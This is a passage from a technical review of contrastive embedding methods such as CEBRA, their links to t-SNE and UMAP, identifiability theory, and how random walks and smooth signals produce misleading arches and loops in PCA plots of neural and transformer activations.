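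| Both | one positive chosen by time and one by label | both of the above, with some outputs trained on time alone |

In the time-only mode, the researcher supplies only the order of the rows and the time offset $\Delta$. Moments from two separate laps of the track form a positive pair only if the offset happens to connect them. An encoder gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so if the laps still overlap on the plot, it is because the neurons behaved similarly on both. Overlap between laps is therefore informative about the neurons in a way that smoothness along one lap is not, since training pulls successive moments together anyway.

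For categorical labels, such as the direction of a reach, CEBRA's label mode picks a random moment with the same category as the reference to be the positive. For continuous labels, such as position, it collects the changes in the label over the time offset, $c_{t+\Delta} - c_t$. It draws one of these changes, adds it to the reference's label and picks the moment whose label is closest to the result. For example, if the rat is at 0.80 metres and the drawn change is 0.05 metres, the positive is a moment when the rat was close to 0.85 metres, possibly on a different lap. If running direction is a label too, the positive must also match the reference's direction.

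This procedure assumes that the same changes are plausible everywhere. In another of their datasets, a monkey reaches in eight directions from a central point, and a change typical of a leftward reach is wrong for an upward one. The supplementary notes suggest collecting the changes separately for each direction or using polar coordinates.

The mode that uses both time and behaviour can reserve some of the encoder's outputs for signals the behaviour labels miss. In the rat example, time and behaviour together guided the first three of the five outputs, and time alone guided the last two. If the neurons carry a slowly changing signal unrelated to the rat's position, it can appear in those last two outputs.

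Plots from the label mode need the most caution as evidence. When a researcher trains on position and then colours the points by position, a smooth band of colour is the result the training was designed to produce. The band still shows that the encoder could find position in the neural activity, which was not guaranteed. But it is weak evidence that position is the main thing the neurons encode, because the labels led the encoder to ignore everything else.

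Sampling can also make the map independent of a variable, such as which animal a row came from. If a researcher draws both the positives and the negatives evenly from all animals, knowing the animal no longer helps to tell a positive from a negative, so the best encoder drops that information. In the formula for the best scores, the animal contributes equally to $p$ and $q$ and cancels out.

### The time offset

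According to the supplementary notes, the time offset specifies the "time-scale of interest". It does this through the ratio $p/q$. If a signal changes so fast that its value at $t$ doesn't help predict its value at $t + \Delta$, the positive is no more similar to the reference in that signal than a random negative is, so the signal doesn't help the encoder. A signal that stays constant throughout the recording doesn't help either, because the negatives share it. A time-only map therefore shows what persists for about $\Delta$ but changes over the recording as a whole, so it can reflect gradual electrode drift as readily as the animal's behavior.

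CEBRA can also misrepresent a repeating signal when the offset is half the signal's period. If activity repeats exactly every 20 rows and the offset is 10, each reference and its positive are at opposite points of the cycle, and CEBRA tries to place them together. The embedding then goes round its loop twice per cycle, so two different states share every point. An offset of 1 or 2 would show the cycle correctly. Trying several offsets is a simple check, but a lower loss at one of them does not make it the right one, because the offset also affects how low the loss can go.

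The offset should also match the window length. Schneider and colleagues used an offset of ten rows with a ten-row window, so the two windows in a time-only positive pair are adjacent but don't overlap. With an offset of 1, the windows would share nine rows. The encoder could then match them from the spikes they share, including random ones, without learning anything about how the activity develops. The software's default offset is 1, which is safe with its default one-row window but not with the ten-row encoder.

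Although CEBRA uses time in this way, it does not learn a model of how activity changes. *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) places it among the methods that do not use dynamic models. A method with such a model learns a rule for calculating the next state from the current one, so a researcher can start from a point beside a loop, apply the rule, and see whether the state returns to the loop. CEBRA provides no such rule, so a loop on its plot can't establish that the activity has an attractor.

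### The link to t-SNE and UMAP

Damrich and colleagues found a close mathematical relation between contrastive methods and the neighbour embeddings of the previous section, although the two look very different. They treat a neighbour embedding as a model of pairs, in which pairs of near neighbours in the original space are the data and random pairs are noise. Points should then be placed on the plot so that the real pairs have high similarity, measured by t-SNE's heavy-tailed curve, $1/(1 + d_{ij}^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ on the plot.

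t-SNE divides each similarity by the sum over all pairs, $Z$, which is expensive to compute for a large dataset. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method, avoids computing it by learning to tell real pairs from random ones and treating $Z$ as one more number to learn. Given a flexible enough model, its best layout is the same as that of t-SNE.

UMAP uses a variant called negative sampling, in which $Z$ is in effect a fixed constant:

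$$\bar{Z} = \frac{n(n-1)/2}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points and $m$ is the number of random pairs for each real one, typically 5. For 64,000 activations, this constant is about 410 million. In t-SNE, $Z$ usually lies between $50n$ and $100n$, or 3.2 to 6.4 million. UMAP's constant is 64 to 128 times as large. To match it, UMAP needs much higher similarities, so it moves linked points closer together. This is why UMAP tends to draw tighter clusters than t-SNE from the same data.

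Damrich and colleagues tested the explanation on images of handwritten digits by varying only the constant. The plot looked like a t-SNE plot at t-SNE's value and like a UMAP plot at UMAP's value. Higher values made the clusters more compact until they began to merge, and very low values made them overlap. They recommend comparing plots made with several values of the constant, because a gap or a bridge between clusters in any single plot may come from the choice of constant rather than the data.

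Damrich and colleagues also optimised t-SNE with InfoNCE, the same family of loss that CEBRA uses. The results were much closer to ordinary t-SNE with 500 negatives than with 5. The plots were qualitatively similar when they trained a neural network to compute the coordinates instead of moving each point freely. They identify the source of the positive pairs, rather than the loss or the network, as the key difference between neighbour embeddings and contrastive methods. Neighbour embeddings take the pairs from a fixed graph of nearest neighbours, while contrastive methods generate them during training, for example by altering one image in two ways.

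By the same reasoning, time-only CEBRA is close to a neighbour embedding whose graph connects each moment to the one $\Delta$ steps later. If successive activations lie side by side on a t-SNE or UMAP plot, they were probably near each other in the original space. On a CEBRA plot, they may form an ordered path because the researcher paired successive moments, even if the activations were far apart. The encoder still has to compute each position from the activations, but this is a weak constraint when the encoder is large and has many inputs.

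The proofs behind this relation assume that the similarities on the plot can match the target probabilities exactly. Damrich and colleagues call this unrealistic because most pairs are not neighbours and should have a probability of zero, which $1/(1 + d_{ij}^2)$ never reaches. Their experiments with the digits suggest that the relation still holds approximately.

### A recipe for transformers

Nothing in CEBRA's algorithm is specific to neurons, and Schneider and colleagues write that its standard encoders can handle up to thousands of input dimensions. The following application to a transformer is hypothetical. It shows which shapes the choice of pairs would produce almost regardless of what the model computes.

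CEBRA can treat a network's layers as time steps. For example, a researcher could run 1,000 passages through Llama 3.1 8B and read the last token's residual stream once in each of the 32 layers, which gives 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. With a one-row window and an offset of 1, the positive for a passage at layer 10 is the same passage at layer 11. The negatives come from any passage at any layer.

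Only about one negative in 32 comes from layer 11, so the encoder can reject most negatives by depth alone. Depth is easy to detect in Llama because activation vectors get longer in later layers. By the formula for the best scores, identifying depth perfectly could lower the loss by up to $\log 32$, or about 3.5, if the temperature allowed it. Identifying which of the 1,000 passages a vector came from could lower it by up to another 6.9, but an encoder with three outputs can arrange 32 layers in order much more easily than it can keep 1,000 passages apart. The embedding would probably be a band that runs smoothly from the first layer to the last. Training would have rewarded that order, so the band would not show that the model refines its answer step by step.

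A shuffled control would show this. If the researcher put the layers in the same random order for every passage, the encoder could still recognise each layer and learn the false order. Layer 7 might then sit between layers 23 and 2 on an equally smooth path. Shuffling the layers differently for each passage would remove any consistent order and should break up the path.

The researcher could remove depth from the comparison by drawing the negatives from other passages at the same layer as the positive. This needs a custom sampling rule, which the software supports. Depth would then cancel out of $p/q$, and the encoder would have to use features of a passage that persist from one layer to the next. The map could show which passages the model treats alike, but it would no longer be suited to showing progress through the layers.

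Stacking the passages into one long table creates a further problem, because the row after the last layer of one passage is the first layer of the next. One positive pair in 32 would join two unrelated passages with an offset of 1, and ten in 32 would with an offset of 10. Both rows of a pair therefore have to come from the same passage, and a longer window would also have to stay within one passage.

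**Tokens as time.** The researcher could instead fix the layer, say layer 16, and follow the activations from token to token through each text. With an offset of one token, the embedding would capture anything that lasts from one word to the next, including short phrases. With an offset of 50 tokens, it would mainly capture properties that change more slowly, such as topic, language and style. Temporal Sparse Autoencoders, covered in a later section, also reward similarity between neighbouring tokens in language models.

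Document boundaries are a more serious problem here than in the layer version. Removing the positive pairs that cross a boundary doesn't solve it, because both members of each remaining positive pair come from the same document. If there are 1,000 documents of equal length, 999 in 1,000 negatives come from a different one. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by recognising the document from its subject or formatting. The plot would then show a separate cluster for each document, and a reader might mistake these clusters for stable states of the model.

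Token position is another shortcut. A positive is always exactly $\Delta$ tokens further on, and a random negative can come from anywhere in a text. An encoder could use the position pattern that Ning and colleagues saw in GPT-2 to lay out every document along the same curve from beginning to end. That curve would contain little information about the texts' content.

Drawing the negatives from other places in the same document removes the document's identity as a clue but leaves position, while drawing them from the same position in other documents does the reverse. No choice of negatives can remove both clues, because the only token that matches the positive in document and position is the positive itself. The researcher could put openings of different lengths before the same passage, so that its words appear at several positions, and pair the copies with each other. But the openings would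 also change the model's context and therefore its activations.

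## Theory: when a contrastive embedding recovers the true variables

The choice of pairs can impose a shape on a CEBRA plot, but it also gives CEBRA a theoretical guarantee that t-SNE and UMAP lack. Under certain conditions, a contrastive encoder provably recovers the hidden variables, known as latents, that generated the data. If a rat's position and speed drove all the activity of a hundred neurons, for example, a perfectly trained encoder would output position and speed, or at least a simple mixture of the two. A loop on the plot would then correspond to a loop in the rat's actual position and speed. This guarantee is the strongest argument for treating the shape of a contrastive embedding as meaningful.

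These proofs concern identifiability. A training objective is identifiable if all its best solutions give the same representation, apart from a stated class of transformations. For CEBRA, that class is usually the invertible linear maps, sometimes with a shift.

### What a linear map can change

Suppose the true state has two variables, $a$ and $b$, and takes four equal steps, two that increase $a$ and then two that increase $b$. An encoder that outputs $3a + b$ and $b$ has recovered both variables up to a linear map.

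| Moment | True state $(a, b)$ | Embedding $(3a + b, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (7, 1) |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (8, 2) |

Both straight stretches stay straight, and the points along each stay evenly spaced. But the right-angled turn becomes a 45° turn, and the steps are now 3 units long before it and 1.4 after it. A reader might conclude that the state slowed down after the turn, although its speed never changed. A point's nearest neighbour can also change. The true state (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 2), but the embedding puts it closer to (0, 2).

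An invertible linear map also keeps loops closed and adds no self-crossings to a path. Conclusions about path length or turning angles need the stronger guarantee that the embedding differs from the true state only by a rotation or reflection, and perhaps a change of overall scale.

### Why two perfect encoders agree

In their supplementary notes, Schneider and colleagues start from the formula for the best scores. Subtracting the scores of two candidate positives, $y_A$ and $y_B$, removes the constant $C(x)$:

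$$\frac{f(x)^{\top}\left[f'(y_A) - f'(y_B)\right]}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(y_A|x)}{q(y_A|x)} - \log\frac{p(y_B|x)}{q(y_B|x)}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the data and the rule for drawing pairs. A second encoder $\tilde f$, trained from a different random start at the same temperature, must therefore produce the same value on the left. If the encoders have $d$ outputs, we can choose $d$ pairs of candidates whose difference vectors point in independent directions. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first run and $\tilde L$ for the second,

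$$L^{\top} f(x) = \tilde L^{\top} \tilde f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = (L^{\top})^{-1} \tilde L^{\top} \tilde f(x)$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so the same linear map converts one embedding into the other for every activation. This proof comes from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), which applies it to a wide family of models.

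With CEBRA's usual settings, two runs should agree even more closely. If one network encodes both members of a pair, swapping them leaves the score unchanged, so the scores of two perfect runs can differ only by a constant. That constant is zero because the embeddings are unit vectors, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself in both runs. All the angles therefore match, and the two embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection.

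Schneider and colleagues call this property consistency and distinguish it from recovering the latents, which requires assumptions about the latents themselves. Consistency hardly depends on how the data were generated.

### From agreement to recovery

A cloud of points is not enough to recover latents that have passed through an unknown curved map. For example, two independent latents might each follow the same bell curve. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre turns a straight path into a spiral. But the rotated latents are still independent and follow the same bell curve, so no method that uses only the cloud can distinguish them from the originals.

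*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) showed that the order of the data can be used to recover latent variables. The method cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each moment came from. With unlimited data, the network's scores give the log density of a moment in each segment, relative to the first segment. If the latents are independent and their variances change between segments, the last hidden layer contains a function of each latent, such as its square or absolute value, up to a linear map. The variances must change in sufficiently different ways, because the method cannot separate two latents whose variances always rise and fall together.

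In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a recovery result for InfoNCE, including the version CEBRA uses, which leaves the positive out of the denominator. They assume that the latents are uniformly distributed on a sphere. They also assume that the latent of a positive is concentrated around that of its reference, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa \cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents and $\kappa$ measures how tightly positives cluster. Finally, the observation map, which turns latents into data, must send different latents to different observations.

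With unlimited negatives, minimising the loss amounts to matching this density. If the match is perfect, the map from latents to embeddings preserves dot products up to a constant factor. A map between spheres with this property must be a rotation or reflection with a change of scale. For latents in a convex region of Euclidean space, such as a box, a similar proof with a distance-based score shows that the embedding recovers them up to a linear map and a shift. Schneider and colleagues rely on these two theorems for CEBRA's time-only mode.

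For unit vectors, an exact match requires a temperature of $1/\kappa$. On an ordinary sphere, CEBRA's default temperature of 1 therefore fits latents whose successive states have an average cosine of 0.31 (72°). At a temperature of 0.1, the average cosine is 0.9 (26°). Smooth trajectories move in much smaller steps. This mismatch may matter little, since linear recovery was almost perfect in simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues even when $\kappa$ was ten times the assumed value. But recovery fell sharply once the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the positives around a reference, because positives then look like negatives.

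Some theorems guarantee less. Under the conditions in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), each latent can be recovered separately, but only up to its own unknown invertible transformation. That transformation can stretch an axis unevenly and bend a straight path, so even straightness on the plot is unreliable.

### States that move in one direction

Zimmermann and colleagues assume that a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse step. A state that circles steadily clockwise violates this assumption. A single CEBRA encoder cannot match such a process exactly, because its score stays the same when the reference and the positive sample swap places.

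González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, add a model of the dynamics. They assume that the latents $x_t$ and observations $y_t$ follow

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = g(x_t)$$

where $F$ is an invertible rule for the next state, $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise and $g$ is the observation map. Training learns a rule $\hat F$ together with the encoder. The learned rule moves the encoded reference one step forward before the loss compares it with the positive. At the optimum, with unlimited data, the encoder outputs $Lx + b$ for some invertible matrix $L$ and shift $b$, and the learned rule is

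$$\hat F(z) = L\,F\!\left(L^{-1}(z - b)\right) + b$$

$\hat F$ converts an embedded point to the true latents, applies the true rule and maps the result back to the embedding. A fixed point of $\hat F$ therefore corresponds to a fixed point of $F$, and nearby states approach one only if the corresponding states approach the other. Claims about attractors, unlike claims about angles, can thus remain true under a linear map.

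González Laiz and colleagues also prove that a shared encoder without a dynamics model cannot identify the dynamics, even if the true dynamics are linear. In their simulations of a rotating state, an encoder similar to time-only CEBRA explained 74% of the variance in the latents, while one with a linear dynamics model explained 99%. The first encoder did much better when the noise was larger than the systematic movement, and they suggest this explains why time-only CEBRA works. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, their own method recovered the latents well, but the learned dynamics model was not meaningfully better than assuming that the state does not change.

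### The assumptions in a transformer

Together, these theorems make five kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data, a flexible encoder and full convergence | Two runs with similar losses may disagree |
| Positives that vary in every latent | A distorted map can have a lower loss than the true geometry |
| A correct model of how the latents change | The encoder cannot match the data, and the dynamics on the plot may be false |
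| An invertible observation map that stays the same | Different states share a point, or one state has several |
| As many embedding dimensions as latents | The encoder merges states, or some outputs have no guaranteed meaning |

**Near-perfect training.** Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and a model that comes close may not recover the true variables. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have almost identical output probabilities even though no linear map relates their representations. In a simple example, one model arranges four clusters around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, and the other in the order A, C, B, D. If the output vectors are long enough, both models assign nearly every input to the right cluster with near certainty, so their losses barely differ.

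Lowering the temperature in CEBRA has much the same effect as lengthening the vectors. When each document forms its own cluster, as it might in the token version of the recipe above, the clusters could therefore be arranged differently in runs with similar losses.

**Variation within pairs.** In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) require that the positive for any reference has some chance of landing in every region the latents visit. Pairing each layer with the next violates this badly, because layer 10 of a passage can be paired only with layer 11 of the same passage. They proved that a distorted embedding can then achieve a lower loss than the true geometry. Their corrected loss makes the true geometry one of the best solutions again, but doesn't rule out the others. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that distances between passages on a plot of such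 an embedding are accurate. Pairing layers that are further apart doesn't help, because both members of a pair still come from the same passage.

The theory assumes that the same rule $F$ applies at every step, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so $F$ changes from layer to layer. A researcher could add the layer number to the latents and treat the whole stack as one rule, but the layer number would rise by exactly 1 at each step, without any noise. The transformer's other computations are also deterministic. The apparent noise in the last token's path comes from other tokens through attention.

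Trajectories across tokens do vary unpredictably, but the bell curve around one predicted point that the theorem assumes describes this variation poorly. After the word "the", the next activation may be in any of thousands of separate places, depending on which word follows. For both kinds of trajectory, the theorem doesn't justify treating a loop or resting point on the plot as an attractor.

**Few layers.** Hyvärinen and Morioka's condition on the variances requires more segments than latents, so using 32 layers as segments could identify at most 31 latents. In one set of simulations with 1,000 trajectories, González Laiz and colleagues needed at least 100 points per trajectory. This is not a general limit, but Llama gives only 64 readings per token, and running more passages would not make any trajectory longer.

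**The observation map.** At the first reading in Llama, two passages that end in the same token have identical vectors, so no encoder can tell them apart. When single observations are incomplete, González Laiz and colleagues combine several time steps. The equivalent here would be to give the encoder several layers at once.

The theorems also require the same map at every step. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions shift between early and late layers, which suggests that the map changes with depth. An encoder might then place the same state at two different points, and a reader would mistake a change in how the model represents something for a change in what it represents.

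**Discrete tokens.** The recovery theorems assume that latents vary continuously, but texts consist of discrete tokens, so only a scattered set of activations can occur. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not need continuity and applies directly to language models, without an added encoder. If two models have final vectors with the same number of dimensions and predict the same probabilities after every text, a linear map relates those vectors. The vocabulary must be larger than the number of dimensions, a condition GPT-2 easily meets with its roughly 50,000 tokens.

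The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last-layer vectors were more closely related by linear maps than those from three earlier layers. This test is loose because models of different sizes make different predictions. Even at the last layer, two models with the same predictions could have token trajectories with different lengths and turning angles.

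**The number of latents.** Nobody knows how many latents would describe a transformer's activations. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that a related theorem, on recovering the variables shared by two views of the same thing, requires knowing the number of those variables in advance. Three normalised outputs can represent at most two continuous latents. If there are more, the encoder has to merge some states, and two paths may cross on the plot only because of this merging. Researchers can add outputs until the loss stops falling, but this shows how many variables help to tell positives from negatives, which may differ from the number the model uses.

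### Agreement between runs

If repeated runs agree, the shape on the plot is unlikely to be the result of one random initialization. But agreement does not show that the network uses the recovered variables, because the proof of consistency depends on the data and the pairing rule and does not involve what later layers do with an activation. Two encoders trained on layers in the same shuffled order could agree perfectly on that false order.

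An embedding can recover a variable that the next computation doesn't use directly, such as vector length. Encoders could order the layers in every run by the length of Llama's activations, which grows from layer to layer. But Llama rescales each vector before passing it to attention or the MLP, which removes its overall length. Length still has an indirect effect, because adding the same output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

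Recovering the true latents would not show that the network uses them, because the theorems define latents by how the data vary. If a passage's topic affected activations along a direction that no later layer uses, CEBRA could recover the topic as reliably as a variable that determines the next word. A linear map can also mix several latents on each axis, so a single axis need not correspond to any one variable in the network.

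Some of the agreement may come from the encoders. Zaliaduonis and colleagues argue that when the pairs do not determine the geometry, the encoder's architecture affects which solution training finds. Encoders with the same design may therefore share a distortion. Researchers can check for this by using encoders with different architectures. They can also run the same analysis on an untrained transformer, where high agreement could not reflect anything the model had learned.

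## Theory: curves and loops that appear without meaningful dynamics

Repeated runs can also produce the same shape because almost any slowly changing data would produce it. The standard example is a random walk, a path on which every step goes in a new random direction. The walk has no goal, stages or resting point, yet PCA turns a long one in many dimensions into a smooth arch. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why. The explanation is relevant to transformers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, much as each step of a walk is added to the current position.

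### From random steps to cosines

In a random walk, the position at time $t$ is

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

where the steps $\xi_t$ are independent and average to zero. We can scale them so that their average squared length is 1. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01. The derivation therefore treats the steps as perpendicular vectors of length 1.

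In the PCA factorisation $X_c = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the path's coordinates along component $k$ are the $k$-th column of $U$ multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_k$. Each column has one entry per time point, so it is a curve over time. These curves are the eigenvectors of $G = X_c X_c^{\top}$, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of centred points.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find them by approximating the walk with one that closes on itself. A shorter route uses the matrix $D$, which subtracts each row from the next. Applied to the centred walk, $D$ returns the steps, because centring doesn't affect differences. The steps are perpendicular and have length 1, so

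$$D\,G\,D^{\top} = I, \qquad \text{and with } K = D^{\top}D, \qquad K\,G\,K = K$$

For curves that average to zero, $G$ is therefore the inverse of $K$, and the two have the same eigenvectors. Multiplying a curve $u$ by $K$ gives $2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$ at every moment except the two ends, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. An eigenvector of $K$ is a curve whose bend is proportional to its height everywhere, and cosines have this property. With $\theta_t = \pi k(t-\tfrac12)/n$ for a walk of $n$ points,

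$$2\cos\theta_t - \cos\theta_{t-1} - \cos\theta_{t+1} = 2\left[1-\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi k}{n}\right)\right]\cos\theta_t$$

The end rows also fit, because these cosines are level at both ends. The eigenvalues of $G$ and the path's coordinates on the plot are then

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}, \qquad \text{PC}_k(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(t-\frac12)}{n}\right)$$

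Four points are enough to see the effect. Each of the three steps below moves the path along a new axis.

| Point | Position | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The plot is a symmetrical U that accounts for 88% of the variance. The path itself never reverses, and every step is at right angles to all the earlier ones. A reader could still take the first component for steady progress and the second for a process that starts, peaks and reverses.

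### Arches and false loops

The first component of a longer walk is half a cosine wave, and the second is a full one. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives a curve that bends twice. Curves made by plotting one wave against another like this are called Lissajous curves.

Plotting the third component against the second gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the positions at about steps 167 and 833 coincide at the crossing. In the full space, 666 perpendicular steps separate these positions, so they are about 26 step lengths apart, compared with 32 for the two ends of the walk. The path never comes close to returning to an earlier state, although a reader who saw only this plot might call the loop a cycle.

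Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The difference between the predicted and actual coordinates was generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. They also simulated steps in 1,000 dimensions that varied more in some directions than in others. The curves were noisier but still recognisable.

A random walk can look orderly under PCA even with fewer dimensions. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a five-dimensional walk that still looks random. With 250 points in 25 dimensions the path starts to look orderly, and in 500 dimensions it moves steadily from left to right. A random walk would also produce both curves in the layer-by-layer plots that the post describes. People had read these curves as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and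 fades.

The turning point of an arch can still carry information. In a walk with equal, independent steps, this point falls halfway through, so a turn elsewhere suggests that the steps vary in size or depend on one another. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* reported systems in which the turn matched the midpoint of a staged development rather than the midpoint in time, but had only a partial proof of why this should happen and advised caution.

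### Why two components hold so much variance

For a long walk, $1-\cos(\pi k/n)$ is close to $\pi^2k^2/2n^2$, so $\lambda_k$ is close to $n^2/\pi^2k^2$. The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, which makes the share of variance in component $k$

$$r_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first two together hold 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%, and the first twelve hold 95%. (One of their intermediate formulas divides by the total before centring, which would give the first component only 20%, but their final formula is correct.)

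A walk with 1,000 points and 999 perpendicular steps of equal length spans 999 dimensions, the most possible for that number of points. Its first two principal components still hold most of its variance because each step shifts every later point, so slow changes across the whole path outweigh fast ones. A high share of variance in two components is therefore weak evidence that a network computes in two dimensions.

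Running PCA on the steps instead of the positions removes this accumulation. For the walk, each component would account for about 0.1% of the squared step length. If a network's steps, as well as its positions, concentrate in a few directions, the case for low-dimensional computation is much stronger.

Random walks as short as the paths in language models would also have most of their variance in two components. The share would be 76% for a walk with 64 points, the number of readings per token in the study of Llama, and 81% for a walk with six points, like the paths of the models that reason in six internal rounds.

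These figures apply to PCA fitted to a single path. If a researcher pools many independent walks, each moves in its own directions, and no two components can explain much of the total variance. If two components do explain much of the variance in pooled data, the passages must therefore have something in common. They may share only a shift that each layer adds to every passage, such as a change in the average activation. This shift traces a single path through the layers, and it can produce an arch for the same reason a random walk does.

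### Drift, momentum and a real resting point

When a long walk has a constant drift, the first component aligns with the drift, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note. The second component is still the same full wave, because it is symmetrical about the midpoint and therefore uncorrelated with steady movement. A plot of the first two components is a wider arch. Momentum carries part of each step into the next. In the limit of a long walk, it doesn't change each component's share of the variance, but in a shorter walk it shifts variance towards the first components.

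Claims about attractors need a comparison with a walk that really has one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein add a pull towards the origin:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Without noise, every path would settle at the origin. In many dimensions, the random steps push the path outwards until the pull balances them, at a distance of

$$r_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 7 step lengths. The path then wanders over a sphere of that radius and almost never returns to the centre. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the plots for $\alpha = 0.0001$ were almost identical to those of a free walk. They began to differ visibly at 0.001 and no longer resembled those of a free walk at 0.1. A system with a resting point can therefore produce the same arch as one without, if the pull towards that point is weak relative to the length of the recording.

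### Smooth and shifted signals

Random walks are one case of a wider problem. Dyer and Kording's commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) describes Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth in time or space, and to short signals that occurred at shifted times. The components oscillated because of the smoothness or the shifts.

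The reason is again a table of similarities. Suppose the similarity between moments $s$ and $t$ depends only on the gap between them, $c(s-t)$, and that time wraps round after $n$ moments. For any wave that fits a whole number of times into the $n$ moments,

$$\sum_t c(s-t)\,e^{i\omega t} = e^{i\omega s}\sum_u c(u)\,e^{-i\omega u}$$

The second sum is the same for every $s$, so multiplying by the table rescales the wave without changing its shape. Sines and cosines are therefore the table's eigenvectors for any function $c$. Signals with a beginning and an end follow this pattern approximately if they are much longer than the time over which they change.

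Konstantin (2012) gives an example in a blog post. Fifty random numbers, each repeated five times, form a vector of 250 entries. The dataset is 1,000 copies of this vector, each shifted by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. The copies are jagged and irregular, but the random shifts make every position in the vector statistically equivalent, so the principal components are sines and cosines.

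Something similar could happen in a transformer. If a feature switches on for a few layers, at a different depth in each passage, PCA of its strength across the layers would give waves, even though the feature switches on only once in any passage. Dyer and Kording add that more specialised methods have the same weakness. For example, jPCA, a method for detecting rotations in neural activity, can show them where none exist.

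### Circles that come from language

Some smooth curves do reflect a property of the data. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curved line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from these frequencies. Such models approximately reproduce the leading eigenvectors of the table

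$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities.

How strongly two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The months' part of the table therefore has the wrap-around form above, and its first two components are a cosine and a sine of the time of year, which form a circle when plotted against each other. Later components are waves with higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes, which add ripples to the circle in further dimensions.

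Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two years falls off roughly as $e^{-|\Delta|/\ell}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them and $\ell$ sets the rate of decline. From this they derived that pairs of components should trace Lissajous curves. The predicted curves matched Wikipedia word embeddings and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, although their overall size was usually wrong. In the word embeddings, the curves have kinks at the two world wars, where many articles about those years break the regular pattern.

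Once a random walk with a pull towards the origin has settled, similarity follows the same exponential pattern, declining by a factor of $1-\alpha$ per step. The walk's curve therefore solves the same equation as the curve of historical years, and a reader can't tell the two apart by shape.

Along a layer trajectory, each vector contains the previous one, so some closeness between neighbouring points is inevitable. By contrast, each year's vector in Gemma comes from a separate prompt, such as "In the year 1776", so accumulation cannot explain why neighbouring years lie close together. Spelling does explain why years such as 1735 and 1835 have similar activations, because Gemma reads digits separately.

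Another way to check whether a loop is real is to measure distances in the full space. December and January are close in the original vectors as well as on the plot, while the random walk's false loop closes only on the plot.

To test how robust the circle is, Karkada and colleagues also erased every association between two months from the table and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" are more common near some months than others. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words such as "one" and "two" did not help.

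The circle in Gemma is therefore a real feature of its activations, but it isn't evidence that the model computes with the calendar, since a simple word embedding has the same circle. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but when a prompt to Gemma makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular through the layers.

### A time-contrastive encoder on a random walk

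CEBRA's time-only mode should also draw a smooth path from a random walk. The matrix $K$ from the derivation above measures how much a curve changes between successive moments:

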